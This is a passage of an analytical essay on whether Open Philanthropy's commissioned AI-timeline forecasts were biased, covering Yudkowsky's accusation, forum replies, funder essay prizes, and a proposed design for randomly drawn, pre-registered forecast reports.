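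Yudkowsky blamed the funder more than the reports' authors, because he thought responsibility lies mainly with whoever selects people to have an opinion and rewards them for it. He thought the funder had selected people who agreed with it and that researchers also knew what it wanted to hear, but he did not estimate how much each contributed. In the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, he described the reports' authors as earnest people who had failed at the hard problem of keeping their beliefs from being shaped by "what plays well with our funders and friends".

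A commissioned report may support its funder's view because the funder chose authors who already agreed, or because the authors wanted to please the funder. These causes need different remedies, since choosing authors at random would prevent only the first.

A separate complaint concerns how Open Philanthropy chose its advisers, and it applies whether the organisation's dates were early or late. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* includes a 2016 passage in which Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, said the technical advisers he had spoken with most about AI were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Steinhardt, all close friends. He acknowledged that they were not a representative sample of researchers and that it was risky to rely too heavily on their thinking. Choosing friends as advisers doesn't necessarily produce late dates, since Amodei now runs Anthropic, which has predicted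 "powerful AI" by early 2027.

### The replies

William MacAskill, Ord, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Matthew Barnett were among those who replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, where commenters' names are public. On the forum LessWrong, several replies came from people who had worked with Open Philanthropy or received its money.

One of them, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, accepted part of the charge. This person said that a median about 30 years away fairly described the funder's view in 2020, if it had to have a single one. But only Cotra's report gave that median. *Semi-informative Priors* gave much later dates and the compute-centric report gave earlier ones, so the funder was not choosing reports to support one date.

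The disagreement between the reports is good evidence that Open Philanthropy tolerated different methods, but weaker evidence against a bias towards late dates. One person wrote two of the three reports, and both reports published before ChatGPT's release gave late dates.

The timing of the compute-centric report therefore matters. Two months after ChatGPT was arguably too soon for a change of policy. Someone who had been heavily involved in the engineering also says that Davidson had the basic model and argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021, then spent about a year adding features, collecting feedback and checking the results. ChatGPT came out about a year after that spreadsheet, so it can't have prompted his conclusion.

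The contributor also said that a nearly final version was ready well before ChatGPT, which leaves open why the report appeared only in January 2023. Expert review is a likely reason, because Open Philanthropy's reports usually went through a long round of it before publication, and nobody in the discussion produced evidence of suppression. But Yudkowsky had asked about the funder's public backing, and an unpublished report didn't help people who forecast earlier dates. If the funder had announced a publication date in advance, there would be much less to dispute.

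Keeping staff's views from grant recipients can't have worked very well once *Biological Anchors* was public, since anyone who wanted a grant could read it. Researchers could look for other signals too. According to one participant, Open Philanthropy wrote of a grant to MIRI that it could have given anything from $0.5 million to $1.5 million, and chose the lowest figure because of the signal it would send.

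Other replies concerned Open Philanthropy's spending. One commenter believed that most of its AI safety funding had targeted scenarios with timelines shorter than 30 years, because those seemed easier to influence. The person who oversaw its work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022 recalled spending significant time on what to do if AI was only ten, five or three years away. In 2021 this person had given a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036, and thought 10% was plenty to justify urgent action. If these accounts are right, the published median was a poor guide to the funder's spending.

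MacAskill's reply counts most against the idea that the funder chose an author who shared its view. He remembered that in 2017 many people, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. His impression was that people around the funder generally expected AGI earlier than Cotra's report did. An author chosen for agreeing with them should have produced a date earlier than 2050.

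The public record could still be biased, though. If MacAskill remembers correctly, Open Philanthropy's best-known report gave a later date than many people around it held privately. Ord's eight dates and the confidential talk in 2018 suggest the same. Readers would then have seen too few early dates because people who held them didn't publish them, not because the funder paid for late ones. MacAskill's account and the story of the talk rest on memory, but Ord read his dates from curves he and his colleagues had drawn in 2017.

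Other participants objected to the word "bad". The critic titotal pointed out that neither AGI nor the catastrophe Yudkowsky fears has happened, so nobody can yet say whose dates were wrong. Barnett added that Cotra had forecast a very demanding milestone, AI that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or by 20–30% a year. He still considered 2050 a reasonable median for that, and his own was around 2045.

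No one in the dispute has shown that Open Philanthropy selected authors because they forecast late dates, and this is hard to check afterwards. Apart from Ord's curves, the evidence about what people privately believed came mostly from memory, and the participants had to guess why reports came out when they did.

### Prizes for changing the funder's mind

A funder can also offer a prize for the best argument, whichever conclusion it supports. In September 2022, the Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its views on AI. It published those views first, including a 20% chance of AGI by 2043, and offered more money for arguments that moved its probabilities further up or down. FTX collapsed in November, before the competition ended, and the Future Fund shut down as a result.

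Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023. Entrants could write about the chance of AGI by 2043, or about the chance that humanity would lose control of AGI and suffer an existential catastrophe. It awarded $225,000 to six essays:

- **$50,000 each.** *AGI and the EMH*, by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, argued from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope argued that human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly become both more capable and dangerous.
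- **$37,500 each.** David Wheaton put the chance that AI would deceive its trainers by default at under 1%. Zach Freitas-Groff used historical comparisons to estimate a fairly low risk of catastrophe.
- **$25,000 each.** Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and Alex Bates that allowing for uncertainty makes the risk look lower.

Yudkowsky was therefore right that the money went to people who argued for lower risk or longer timelines. But only *AGI and the EMH* was mainly about timelines, and one essay is almost no evidence of whether the judges preferred late dates.

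The pattern on risk isn't decisive either. If each winner had been equally likely to argue for more risk or less, all six would argue in the same direction about 3% of the time. But if 80% of the strong entries argued for less risk, all six winners would do so 26% of the time, even with impartial judges. Such an imbalance is plausible, since a funder already known for worrying about AI attracts critics who think it worries too much. Distinguishing biased judging from an imbalance in the entries would require counting how many of the strong losing entries argued for more risk and how many for less.

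A contest is a poor substitute for a commission, even when the judges are fair, because the funder pays after reading the conclusion. People enter only if they think they could win, and an essay that confirms the date the funder already expects is unlikely to win a prize for changing the funder's mind. Contest entries can include arguments that the funder has missed, but the winning entries aren't a representative sample of what informed people believe.

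### A workable design

The $225,000 that Open Philanthropy spent on prizes would pay for ten commissioned reports at $22,500 each. A funder could organise them like this:

1. **Publish the pool.** List about 300 people by fixed rules, with set shares for academic AI researchers, company researchers, economists and experienced forecasters.
2. **Fix the event.** Give everyone the same definition of transformative AI, such as Cotra's growth test, and ask for the chance of arrival by 2030, 2040, 2060 and 2100, as well as a median date.
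3. **Collect short forecasts.** Ask everyone in the pool these questions before the draw, and keep the answers sealed.
4. **Draw the authors by lot.** Do it in public, with a reserve list in case people refuse.
5. **Register every commission.** Record the author, fee, question and deadline before the work starts.
6. **Publish everything together.** Release all the reports on one day, including unfinished ones, with the sealed forecasts and a summary that gives each report the same space.

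The register should cover payments made through other organisations. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's accusation searched Open Philanthropy's grants for Steinhardt's forecasts and found nothing, because the funder had paid Hypermind directly.

Forecasters should also be free not to name a median. Yudkowsky said that it is better for a forecaster to say "I don't know" than to say a lot of wrong things. A report that explains why nobody can give a date is a legitimate result, and leaving such reports out would bias the set towards people who feel confident.

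Drawing authors by lot removes the bias in choosing them but not the effect of chance. In the earlier example with 100 forecasters, ten authors drawn by lot would on average include two with a date of 2030, but any one draw could include more. If dates in the pool have a standard deviation of 15 years, the average of ten randomly drawn dates can differ from the pool's average by nine years in either direction.

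The short forecasts reduce this problem. The funder can take the average starting date of the whole pool and add the average change that the ten authors made while writing. If the pool's average is 2048 and the authors finish, on average, four years earlier than they started, the best estimate of what the whole pool would conclude after the same work is 2044. If the changes have a standard deviation of five years, the margin of error is about three years instead of nine. This assumes that everyone in the pool gives a starting date and everyone drawn agrees to write. In practice some people will decline, so the summary should report how many did and any starting dates they gave.

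### What the design cannot fix

Whoever defines the pool still has a large influence on the dates. The eight people in Ord's 2017 exercise, himself included, had a middle date of 2034, while the researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey had a median of 2061. The questions differed, but a funder in 2017 could have drawn authors fairly from either group and got very different reports. Steinhardt thought Open Philanthropy's main influence on the benchmark forecasts was his use of Hypermind rather than Good Judgment, a company known for its superforecasters. Publishing the rules for the pool lets critics see such choices.

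Authors paid a fixed fee may also tailor a forecast to what they guess the funder wants, in the hope of more work. This is hard to detect, because it could explain almost any forecast. Yudkowsky suspected it of superforecasters who had expected the largest AI training run in 2024 to cost $35 million, while *Biological Anchors* had predicted runs costing $1 billion by 2025. He replied that the funder might secretly have wanted forecasts more conservative than its own. Another participant pointed out that one could as easily claim the funder wanted more extreme forecasts, to make its own views look moderate.

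An experiment could test whether sponsors influence forecasts. Two funders, one known to expect early dates and the other late dates, could each sponsor half of the reports, with authors assigned at random. If authors assigned to the first funder moved their forecasts earlier relative to the other group, the sponsor probably had an effect. Ten authors would be too few to detect a small difference, but the funders could pool the results of several rounds.

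Finally, a funder can publish ten reports on the same day but can't make people read all of them. If two forecast 2030 and each gets 20 times as many readers as each of the other eight, those two will account for 83% of all readings. They take up only a fifth of the joint summary, but a newspaper can still quote one of them and ignore the rest.
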